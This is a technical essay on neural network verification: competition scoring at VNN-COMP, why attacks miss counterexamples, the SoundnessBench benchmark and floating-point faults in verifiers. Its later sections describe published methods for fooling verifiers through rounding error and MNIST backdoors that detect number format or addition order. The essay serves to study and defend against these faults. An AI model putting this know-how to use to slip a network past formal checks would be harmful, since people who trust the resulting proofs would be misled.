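The middle category protects a tool that finds a real counterexample close to the boundary but whose arithmetic differs slightly from the organisers'. It does not penalise a correct proof. The table applies the rule to the small network and compares it with a checker that allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on both inputs and outputs.

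| Instance | True label | Proposed input | Tolerance on both | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, region −1 to 1 | Unsafe | 0.85, with h = −0.145 | Accepts | Accepts, and overrules "unsat" |
| b = 0.64505, region −1 to 1 | Safe | 0.85, with h = 0.00005 | Accepts | Gives points, but does not overrule "unsat" |
| b = 0.5, region −1 to 0.8245 | Safe | 0.8246, with h = −0.00022 | Accepts | Rejects |

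In the second row, a tool that answers "sat" and a tool that answers "unsat" would both receive points. Contradictory answers can therefore still score under the 2026 rule, but the doubtful counterexample no longer counts as evidence about the label. Anyone who takes labels from the published results should not treat competition points as support for a label.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not remove every numerical difficulty. ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, so rounding error can determine whether an input very close to the boundary passes or fails. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but the result still depends on the software. The organisers also run the check on the type of machine each team chose for its tool, so the same borderline input could in principle pass for one team and fail for another.

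### Who has to prove what

The true label of most competition instances is unknown in advance, so the organisers need a rule for when tools disagree. In 2021, tools did not have to supply counterexamples, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes two ways of settling disagreements without them. One was a vote among the tools. The other, "odd-one-out", counted a result as wrong only if a single tool differed from all the others, and ignored the instance in any other disagreement. The choice between them affected the ranking and was one reason two tools shared third place.

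The organisers called both methods imperfect, because the tool that disagreed might have been right. A vote is especially unreliable for unsafe instances. If five tools share a faulty bound and answer "unsat", while a sixth finds a real counterexample, the sixth is outvoted even though its counterexample is the only conclusive evidence.

Under current rules, when tools disagree, a "sat" answer counts as correct if and only if the tool that gave it supplies a valid counterexample, no matter how many others answered "unsat". A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a single rejected counterexample cancels the points from fifteen correct answers.

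On three instances of the 2026 aircraft benchmark, for example, the organisers penalised ACT while at least six other tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered "unsat". ACT must have answered "sat", since "unsat" would have agreed with the others. Its answers counted as wrong because they lacked valid counterexamples, regardless of how many tools disagreed.

The rule is stricter for "sat" than for "unsat", because an "unsat" counts as correct unless some tool supplies a valid counterexample. ACT received credit for proofs on all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT got this credit because nobody refuted its proofs, which is weaker evidence than checking them would be. A false proof caused by rounding or a bug can therefore go unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues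 want "unsat" answers to come with proofs that others can check.

### Rejected answers in 2026

The organisers publish a combined count of incorrect results and missing counterexamples for each tool. The table gives these counts for the main track, with the benchmarks where they arose.

| Tool | Count | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, CORA 89, aircraft 46, SAT ReLU 42, thirteen others 117 |
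| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, aircraft 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |

The other five tools had none. Agate accounts for 84 per cent of the total of 1,135. Its developer, David Shriver, says in the report by Ladner and colleagues that the main reason was a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for submission, which made them invalid.

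The detailed results fit that explanation. On the aircraft networks, all 46 of Agate's rejected answers were on unsafe instances, and the benchmark has 47 such instances. On safeNLP, Agate had 661 rejected answers, and the benchmark has 662 unsafe instances. Agate probably gave the correct label in nearly all of these cases but submitted an input that did not support it.

Because of the bug, Agate scored −97,530 points on safeNLP. If the organisers had accepted those 661 counterexamples, it would have scored 8,230, the same as SuperSimple. Its 254 proofs were all on benchmarks where it lost more points in penalties than the proofs earned. A negative total counts as 0, so Agate's overall score was 0.

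A large count in this table is therefore poor evidence that a tool's search is unsound. It may reflect false proofs, attacks that accept inputs outside the region, or a fault in the last few lines of code before submission. In an earlier case, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the evaluation penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for a minor difference in output format, although both could correctly identify safe and unsafe instances. The organisers planned to score such formatting errors as 0 in future, and to catch problems earlier by running the scoring program when teams submit their tools.

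Someone labelling instances outside a competition can avoid this problem by running the three-step check on the saved file, after all conversion and rounding, as well as on the values in the attack's memory. If the check fails, the input can still be a starting point for another search, but it does not justify labelling the instance unsafe.

### From two answers to one label

If the attack finds a valid counterexample but the search returns "safe", the instance is unsafe. Probably either the programs worked on different instances, through one of the mismatches above, or an error made the proof invalid. The quickest way to find out which is to compare the limits, scaling and inequality that each program used. Rerunning the verifier with the region reduced to the single point x also helps. If it still returns "safe" even though h(x) ≤ 0, the fault must be in how it reads the instance, its arithmetic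 or its code, because no splitting was necessary.

If h(x) is within rounding error of 0, its sign needs a more careful check. Exact arithmetic gives the sign for the stored network, and the software that will run the network gives the sign in use. If the two signs differ, the record should state whether the label describes the stored network or the network as run.

In the table below, "found" and "unsafe" mean that the method returned an input that passed the check without tolerance. An input that fails the check counts as "not found" for the attack and "undecided" for the search.

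| Attack | Search | Label | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Unsafe | Unsafe | Save one of the inputs with its recomputed output |
| Found | Undecided | Unsafe | Save the input and stop the search |
| Found | Safe | Unsafe | Compare how the programs read the instance; if they agree, look for a fault in the verifier and recheck its other proofs |
| Not found | Unsafe | Unsafe | Save the search's input; try other attack settings if the attack will be used again |
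| Not found | Safe | Safe, provided that the proof is sound | Save the verifier's version and settings; if the lower bound is close to 0, repeat the proof in higher precision or with another verifier |
| Not found | Undecided | Undecided | Allow more time, or try a stronger attack or tighter bounds; if neither method succeeds, report the instance as undecided |

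## Unsafe instances that the attack misses

If the attack finds no counterexample but the search returns a valid one, the attack has missed an unsafe instance. On the small network, we can see the long ramp lead most runs away from the notch. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, but tests on real networks suggest several causes. Few starting points may lead to a counterexample, the gradient may vanish or point away from it, only isolated combinations of values may break the property, or h may fall only slightly below 0. Several of these can occur in one instance.

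### Small basins of attraction

The *basin of attraction* of a low point is the set of starting points from which the attack reaches it. With small steps, the notch in the small network has a basin far wider than its interval of counterexamples. If a basin is tiny, whether the attack reaches the low point depends on where the restarts happen to begin. For example, on the MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, the attack found many of the counterexamples only with 10,000 restarts.

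Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) saw a milder form of this in *SoundnessBench* when they ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on a network with planted counterexamples. The verifier identified between 55.6 and 66.7 per cent of the unsafe instances, depending on the seed. They attribute the variation to the random starting points of its PGD attack.

### Flat and misleading gradients

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against attacks, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the counterexamples. Some included a step with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some made the gradient vanish or explode. By adapting their attacks to each obstacle, they broke six of the seven defences completely and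 the other one partly. For a step with no useful derivative, for example, they ran the real network forwards and used a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. Later test suites guard against obfuscated gradients, for instance by including Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

An accurate gradient can also lead PGD away from a counterexample, as it does on the ramp. This probably happened with the aircraft networks in the 2026 competition. NNV begins by testing a fixed number of sampled inputs, while SuperSimple and n2v use PGD. In Ladner and colleagues' results, NNV found counterexamples for all 47 unsafe aircraft instances, and the two PGD tools found 38 each. Among the first 99 instances, NNV took 7.2 to 8.3 seconds on each unsafe one and about 18 seconds or more on each one it proved safe, so the sampling stage probably found the counterexamples. If a limited number of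 samples was enough, those counterexamples were not especially rare, and the gradients must have led the PGD runs away from them.

The comparison reverses as the number of inputs grows.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Counterexamples, NNV | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 47 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 645 | 662 |
| CORA (image classification) | 784 or 3,072 | 104 | 126 |
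| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 12 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 10 | 35 |

Adding a sampling stage to the attack is worthwhile for networks with only a few inputs, because samples can cover a five-dimensional region reasonably well. They cannot cover a region with thousands of dimensions, where even an imperfect gradient is better than none.

### Binary networks and Boolean formulas

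*Binarised* networks use the sign function to restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and +1. This function is flat except for a jump at 0, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere. A PGD attack that uses this slope computes a gradient of 0 and never leaves its starting point.

The 2026 competition included three binarised networks that recognise road signs. The benchmark has 45 instances, from three images per network and five radii. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found counterexamples for 22. PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, found one. No tool proved any instance safe. SuperSimple and n2v entered every benchmark but do not appear in the results for this one. The flat gradients would explain their absence, though the tools may also have been unable to process these networks.

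SAT ReLU makes the problem easier to study because its labels are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random Boolean formulas, 50 of which have a solution. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and consists of *clauses*, which are conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied. Manino encoded each formula as a ReLU network whose inputs range from 0 to 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. An input is a counterexample exactly when every value is 0 or 1 and the values form a solution.

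For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the benchmark's networks have c + 2v ReLUs. The following construction uses the same number. For each clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three terms, where a variable counts as xᵢ and a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. Then define

V = Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),  B = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ) − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)],  h = max(V, B).

When every input is 0 or 1, V is the number of clauses that the assignment violates, and B is 0. Otherwise, B is positive. So h is 0 at a solution and positive everywhere else.

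Suppose the attack runs on the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", starting at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) with a small step. Initially V = 0.4 and B = 0.6, so the attack lowers B by reducing all three inputs. Once their sum falls below 0.5, V exceeds B, and the attack raises all three inputs again. This repeats, and h stays near 0.5 until the run ends. Setting x₁ to 1 and the other two to 0 would give a counterexample, but the attack doesn't reach it because the three inputs have the same slope, so the sign step always moves them together.

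The formula has even less influence near the centre of the region. If every input is 0.5, each clause has a sum of 1.5, so V and its slope are both 0. Only B has a slope, and following it rounds each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, whatever the formula is. The attack is then little better than choosing an assignment at random. A random assignment satisfies one clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, and 100 independent clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

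SuperSimple found valid counterexamples for 34 of the 50 formulas with a solution, but eight tools found all 50, including n2v, which uses PGD for falsification. SobolBox found 49 with a special mode that rounds its samples to 0 or 1 and searches only those combinations. When a property can fail only at particular values, the attack should try those values directly.

### Counterexamples close to the boundary

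With b = 0.6449, the minimum of h in the small network is −0.0001. The instance is unsafe, but its counterexamples fill an interval only about 0.000033 wide. With small steps, every run that starts above 0.7 still arrives near x = 0.85, but a run with α = 0.001 visits points 0.001 apart, so the chance that one of them is a counterexample is about 3.3 per cent. A single restart therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a counterexample, compared with 15 per cent when b = 0.5, and 20 restarts all miss about 90 per cent of the time.

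A smaller step works here because steep slopes on both sides lead to the counterexamples, and APGD chooses such a step automatically. In a network with many inputs, the counterexamples may be just as close to the boundary but have no slope leading to them. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples of this kind.

### SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues cite a case from the 2023 competition in which false "safe" answers went unrefuted. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proving every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant could refute any of these results, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples, so that the true label is known even if every tool misses them. Roland Zimmermann and others had planted counterexamples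 in 2022 to expose weak attacks, but theirs did not need to withstand strong ones.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They draw 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values each, and give each input one of two classes at random. The region around each has a radius of 0.2 or 0.5, and no two regions overlap.
2. In ten of the regions they choose a point to become a counterexample. Every value differs from the centre by 98 to 100 per cent of the radius, so the point lies close to a corner of the box. The other ten regions have no planted point, which prevents developers from assuming that every instance is unsafe.
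3. They train the network to give the wrong class at the planted points and the right class at the inputs that a PGD attack finds.
4. They attack the finished network and keep only the planted instances on which every attack fails.

The two training goals conflict, because the attack tends to find the planted point and training then removes it. Zhou and colleagues use two techniques to prevent this. First, the loss stops falling once the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point, so h stays only just below 0 there. An ordinary cross-entropy loss has no such limit and makes the counterexample easier to find. In a test on four settings with five training runs each, the average number of counterexamples that stayed hidden, out of ten, was between 5.8 and 10 with the limit and at most 1.2 without it.

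The second technique is to train on the attack's results from the last 300 passes through the data instead of only the latest. Otherwise, correcting the network at new points undoes earlier corrections at old ones. In the same four settings, training on only the latest results, or on those from the last ten passes, left no hidden counterexamples.

The final filter, much stronger than an ordinary test, runs PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps on each instance, followed by AutoAttack. The networks misclassified all 260 planted points as intended, and 206 instances passed the filter. The collection covers 26 networks of nine designs, some with ReLUs and others with smooth activation functions.

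On two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lie from the nearest correctly classified input that PGD could find. The mean distance, taken as the largest change to any input value, was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in a region of radius 0.5 on the first network and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ in a region of radius 0.2 on the second. The first network has 25 inputs. If the counterexamples filled only a box extending 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ from its centre in each direction, an input chosen at random from the region would land in it with a probability of about 10⁻⁸².

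Zhou and colleagues conclude that the counterexamples are hard to find because they are so close to the boundary. This is probably only part of the explanation, because AutoAttack shrinks its steps automatically and still failed. Training also corrected the network wherever PGD had found a counterexample, so the planted counterexamples that survived are likely the ones that PGD can't reach by following the gradient.

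### What complete verifiers did with the hidden counterexamples

With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, complete verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples. The table gives the number of instances, out of 206, on which each tool found a counterexample or wrongly answered "safe". Splitting activations is the general form of splitting ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues report averages by type of network, so the counts here are calculated from those averages and the number of instances per network. For Marabou, more than one number of successes is consistent with the averages.

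| Verifier | Counterexamples found | False "safe" answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 6 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 10 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 3 to 12 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 3 to 21 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN, when it split activations, gave as many wrong answers as right ones and left the other 186 instances undecided. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process the 20 vision transformer instances, so their lack of errors covers only 186.

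All the false answers from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were on networks with *average pooling*, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The width of the patch is called the kernel size, and the distance it moves at each step is called the stride. The bounding library auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the two were equal. When they differed, it gave invalid bounds without a warning. Both verifiers use this library, so their agreement on these instances was not independent evidence. The library's developers used the test cases to help fix the error.

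Marabou gave its 29 false answers on a network with tanh, a smooth activation function, and on the vision transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in how Marabou works with an external optimisation program, but had not found the exact cause. No tool gave a false "safe" on the ordinary ReLU networks without average pooling.

A verifier that passes this test may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues added artificial faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on four networks to see which the benchmark would reveal. One fault made the verifier discard a random share of its new cases without examining them. The verifier gave no false "safe" answers until that share reached 38 to 45 per cent, depending on the network and the tool. The other fault shrank the input region and the ranges of the inner layers, and the benchmark revealed it only when the reduction reached 26 to 50 per cent. The benchmark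 may miss smaller faults partly because the verifiers often run out of time before they can give any answer.

The 2026 competition used a new version of SoundnessBench with two ReLU networks and 60 instances, and an average limit of 150 seconds.

| Tool | "Sat" | "Unsat" | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
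| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN's 45 counterexamples look like great progress since the original experiment, but the networks are different and the time limit is longer. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so its developers knew the design well. Vibecheck's 39 counterexamples are better evidence that the difficulty is now manageable, because a different team built it. The counts do not show whether the two tools found the counterexamples by splitting cases or with a stronger attack.

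The vision transformer benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could break. They warn that the remaining instances may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers, which is the weakness SoundnessBench was meant to address. This is a further reason for caution about ACT's 200 unrefuted proofs on the vision transformer benchmark.

### Early comparisons with exact answers

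In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to compute the size of the smallest input change that alters the decision of a small MNIST classifier. An attack can only overestimate this distance. If the true distance were 0.04 and the attack's best result 0.05, every region with a radius from 0.04 to just under 0.05 would be unsafe, but the attack would find nothing there. Carlini and colleagues also used exact distances to judge a defence without relying on any attack. They proved that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, increased the smallest change by a factor of 4.2 on the examples they studied.

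In 2019, Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used mixed integer programming to extend the comparison to complete test sets. For one MNIST network and ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved the rest safe. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they studied, their method found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack.

Both methods have improved since then. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, so an attack that was strong in 2019 is no longer a fair standard. Exact methods can now settle far more instances. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original runs on the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 aircraft instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those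 regions allow only one pixel to change.

### Does a strong attack rarely miss in practice?

People who rely on attacks can object that SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU are artificial, and that a good attack finds nearly every counterexample in ordinary networks. The 2026 results allow a rough test of this claim. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on nine of the benchmarks in SuperSimple's results. For these benchmarks, the table shows how many instances SuperSimple's PGD attack left without a valid counterexample, and how many of those were unsafe.

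| Benchmark | No valid counterexample from PGD | Unsafe among them |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 418 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 148 | 9 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 121 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter (older instances made harder) | 96 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 66 | 16 |
| Distribution shift (altered digits) | 64 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 59 | 0 |
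| Cersyve (control systems) | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 1,172 | 25 |

Labelling every miss (an instance where the attack found no counterexample) "safe" would have been correct about 98 per cent of the time, or about 99 per cent excluding SAT ReLU. This supports the reply, especially as SuperSimple's attack is simple. But all the errors fall on two benchmarks, and the attack's output would not have identified those two in advance. On the aircraft networks, 6 per cent of the misses were unsafe.

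The test also leaves out the instances that no tool can settle, because it can count a miss only when another tool settles the instance. These instances matter most, since they may be unsafe more often. BaB-Attack found few further counterexamples among such hard instances, but left most of the labels unknown. In SoundnessBench, unusually, the instances with planted counterexamples have known labels even when every tool fails. SoundnessBench hid these counterexamples with a form of adversarial training, which developers also use to defend ordinary image classifiers. Nobody has shown that ordinary adversarial training hides counterexamples this well when no one plants them, but a failed PGD attack is still least reassuring on a network trained against PGD.

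SobolBox provides another test because it answers "unsat" based on a search alone. It samples the region with a Sobol sequence, which covers it more evenly than random points would. It then refines the most extreme outputs with two optimisation methods, searches around the results for violations, and decides from the range of outputs found.

In a simplified version on the small network, the result depends heavily on the samples. With b = 0.5 and eleven evenly spaced inputs, the lowest sample is h = 0.14 at x = 0.8, and following the slope down from there leads into the notch. With nine evenly spaced inputs, the lowest sample is h = 0.2 at x = −1. The function doesn't slope downward from there within the region, so the tool would wrongly label the instance safe.

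In the competition, the organisers accepted 204 "unsat" answers from SobolBox and penalised it twice. Acceptance does not confirm an answer, but α,β-CROWN's proofs confirm 195 of the 204. Those 195 came from four benchmarks in which α,β-CROWN settled every instance. The other nine were on cGAN, an image-generation benchmark of 21 instances, where α,β-CROWN found 12 counterexamples and proved 8 instances safe. Unless one of those counterexamples passed only within the output tolerance, the proofs cover eight of SobolBox's nine answers, bringing the confirmed total to 203.

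Both penalties were also on cGAN. By the same reasoning, SobolBox received them for two unsafe instances, on which it either answered "unsat" or submitted an invalid counterexample. Even if both were false "unsat" answers, that would be only 2 out of 206.

This is a good record for a method without proofs, but nearly all of it comes from networks with two to five inputs, where samples can cover the region well. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, SobolBox found counterexamples for only 203 of the 662 unsafe instances. It had no accepted "unsat" answers and no penalties there. If it had labelled every remaining instance "safe", it would have been wrong 459 times.

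## Instances that branch and bound leaves open or labels wrongly

In exact arithmetic, a "safe" label from branch and bound is a proof that the instance is safe. In practice, programs run out of time on some instances without labelling them, and a coding fault or rounding error occasionally makes them label an unsafe instance "safe".

### Why some searches cannot finish

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but decades of research have found no method that finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The SAT ReLU benchmark illustrates the difficulty by encoding Boolean formulas as ReLU networks of about the same size. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also solve every formula quickly.

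A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that the search tree can also grow exponentially, so verifiers split as little as possible.

Faster hardware deepens a full search tree only slightly, because each further split per branch doubles the number of cases. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the faster version of β-CROWN examined about 1,760 cases per second on the Base network. At that rate, the 116 seconds allowed for an aircraft instance are enough for a tree in which every branch has 16 splits. An hour is enough for 21, so 31 times as much time adds only five splits per branch. Verifiers can handle networks with thousands of ReLUs only because most branches end early, when a bound rises above 0.

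A single open case leaves the instance undecided. The main loop in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) runs until no case is open or the time limit has passed, so a search that times out with one of a million cases open returns the same answer as one that has closed none. The share of closed cases is also a poor guide to the true label, because any counterexample must lie in the cases still open.

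### Loose bounds

Branches end earlier when the bounds are tighter, but bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each ReLU add up to 3. If every value in one layer can vary by ±0.1, interval arithmetic allows the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs to vary by ±0.3. After six layers, the range is ±72.9.

Linear relaxations give much tighter bounds because they preserve cancellations between terms, but they lose accuracy at every unstable ReLU. If the input of a ReLU ranges from −r to r, the upper line of the relaxation is up to r/2 above the true output. Wider ranges therefore loosen the bound, because more ReLUs are unstable and each adds a larger error, which the next layer multiplies by its weights.

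Training can limit the problem. *Regularisation* adds training penalties that keep a network simple, for example by keeping its weights small. A weakly regularised network tends to have larger weights and so wider ranges. Some developers also penalise unstable ReLUs or loose bounds directly. In the BaB-Attack experiments, networks trained to make proofs easier left almost no hard instances.

Depth is a less reliable sign that branch and bound will leave an instance open. With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN needed far fewer cases on Wang and colleagues' Deep network than on their Base network. The two sets of instances differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a deeper network can be easier to verify.

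### Margins close to 0

The closer the minimum of h is to 0, the tighter the bounds have to be. In the small network, with a slope of 0 for ReLU B, the first lower bound on h over the whole region is b − 1.5. The first candidate counterexample is x = 1, where h = b + 0.3. If b is above 1.5, the bound proves the instance safe. If b is −0.3 or lower, the candidate is a counterexample. Only the instances between these values need a split, and within this range the label changes from unsafe to safe as b rises past 0.645.

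Within that range, the search takes longer as b approaches 0.645. The table shows how many times a search has to halve the interval around x = 0.85 if it always splits at the midpoint and keeps the slope of 0.

| Distance of the minimum from 0 | Unsafe instance | Halvings | Safe instance | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | b = 0.59 | 6 | b = 0.7 | 7 |
| 0.0055 | b = 0.6395 | 10 | b = 0.6505 | 11 |
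| 0.00055 | b = 0.64445 | 14 | b = 0.64555 | 15 |

Better slopes would remove the growth on the safe side of this network, because B is then the only source of looseness near the notch. Larger networks have many such sources. They also have many inputs, so h may be close to 0 in many parts of the region, and the search has to repeat the work in each one.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images step by step to find the brightness at which a verifier's answer changed. The solver often became extremely slow near that point, and they had to replace their binary search with a coarser one whenever it exceeded a time limit.

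### Why an attack can finish in seconds

The amount of computation a PGD attack needs does not depend on the number of cases. Twenty restarts of 100 steps take 2,000 gradients, whether ten ReLUs are unstable or ten thousand. At one millisecond per gradient, the attack takes two seconds. If one start in ten leads to a counterexample, twenty restarts will find one with a probability of about 88 per cent, even if a proof about the same region would need more cases than any computer could examine.

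A search may also have to go deep before its candidate counterexamples stop being spurious. With 1,000 unstable ReLUs, one branch can take 1,000 splits, but a search that explores the tree level by level may get no deeper than about 16 splits in two minutes.

### A sound algorithm in an imperfect program

Branch and bound never labels an unsafe instance safe if it computes with exact real numbers and its code has no mistakes. Coding mistakes do occur, such as the pooling fault in auto_LiRPA, but rounding can produce a false label even when the code does exactly what its developers intended.

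In the small network with b = 0.642, the minimum of h is −0.003, so the instance is unsafe. With A on and B off, h is b + 4.2 − 5.7x, which is lowest at x = 0.85. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits after every operation and, as computers normally do, rounds ties to the even digit.

| Step | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 × 0.85 | 4.845 | 4.84 | 4.85 |
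| 4.2 minus the result | −0.645 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| Plus b = 0.642 | −0.003 | 0.002 | −0.008 |

With ordinary rounding, the bound is above 0, so the program discards a case that contains a counterexample. The same happens in the neighbouring case, where both ReLUs are on, so the search returns "safe". The last column shows the remedy, *outward rounding*, which always rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up.

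Real programs keep more digits, but each ReLU may add up thousands of terms, and the errors pass from layer to layer. Verifiers often use single precision (32 bits) on graphics processors because it is faster. These processors also add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, which can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

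LP and MIP solvers can also cause errors, because they stop once a solution meets the constraints and the conditions for a minimum to within a small tolerance. The minimum they report may therefore be slightly too high. If the true minimum of h is −10⁻⁷ and the solver reports 10⁻⁷, a verifier that compares the reported value with 0 will wrongly label the instance safe.

### Counterexamples to instances already proved safe

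Jia and Rinard tried to produce such errors without altering the network. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each instance into a mixed integer program for the commercial solver Gurobi. They trained one small convolutional network for MNIST (ε = 0.1) and one for CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255). The attack had three steps for each test image.

1. Darken the image until the verifier only just calls it safe. The target was a brightness at which a further reduction of less than 10⁻⁷ would change the answer.
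2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region with the lowest margin, to within 10⁻⁷.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. Keep each change that lowers the margin, and stop after 1,000 rounds.

The third step relies on rounding errors in the network's output. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off. Some of these jumps can push a tiny positive margin below 0.

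The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five programs for computing convolutions, making 320 attempts. The table shows how many attempts found a counterexample to an instance that MIPVerify had labelled safe.

| Convolution program | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
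| GPU, cuDNN standard | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 attempts. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate, was the easiest to exploit. In 35 attempts, the third step began with a margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and all 35 succeeded. In 18 of these, the input was already a counterexample before any random change. Many attempts failed because the verifier timed out and left too large a margin.

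Jia and Rinard first moved every image to the edge of safety, and few ordinary test images lie so close to it. Their 26 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often MIPVerify is wrong. But someone who can choose the inputs can do the same, so the result matters wherever a system relies on the proofs for protection.

Looser bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN, which cannot decide every instance, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Jia and Rinard could still make it wrongly prove instances safe by designing a network for the purpose. Verifiers often merge a layer of ReLUs that are always on with the next layer by multiplying their weights in advance. The running network computes one layer at a time and rounds differently, and in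 the designed network this difference decided the class. Jia and Rinard found counterexamples with all five convolution programs.

### Networks that behave differently in use

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its "safe" answers are true of the network in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if they are true of the network as it runs, with a particular number format and order of operations. In 2021, Zombori and others had built a network that exploited numerical errors in a verifier's solver. When Szász and colleagues retested that attack, it worked only against verifiers that use optimisation in some form. Their own attack works even if the verifier makes no error about the exact network.

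A backdoor can use an added neuron to detect how the computer does arithmetic. For example, a neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Further neurons use this result to change the network's predictions. An MNIST network with such a backdoor had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in one format and 0.11 per cent in the other.

Other versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11 per cent when given images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when given them in batches of ten.

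Szász and colleagues then tested whether ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN in both precisions, would prove the networks safe on the first 100 MNIST test images. A set-up passed if it proved none of the images safe.

| Backdoor responds to | Set-ups that passed, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 |
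| Order of addition, hardest | 0 |

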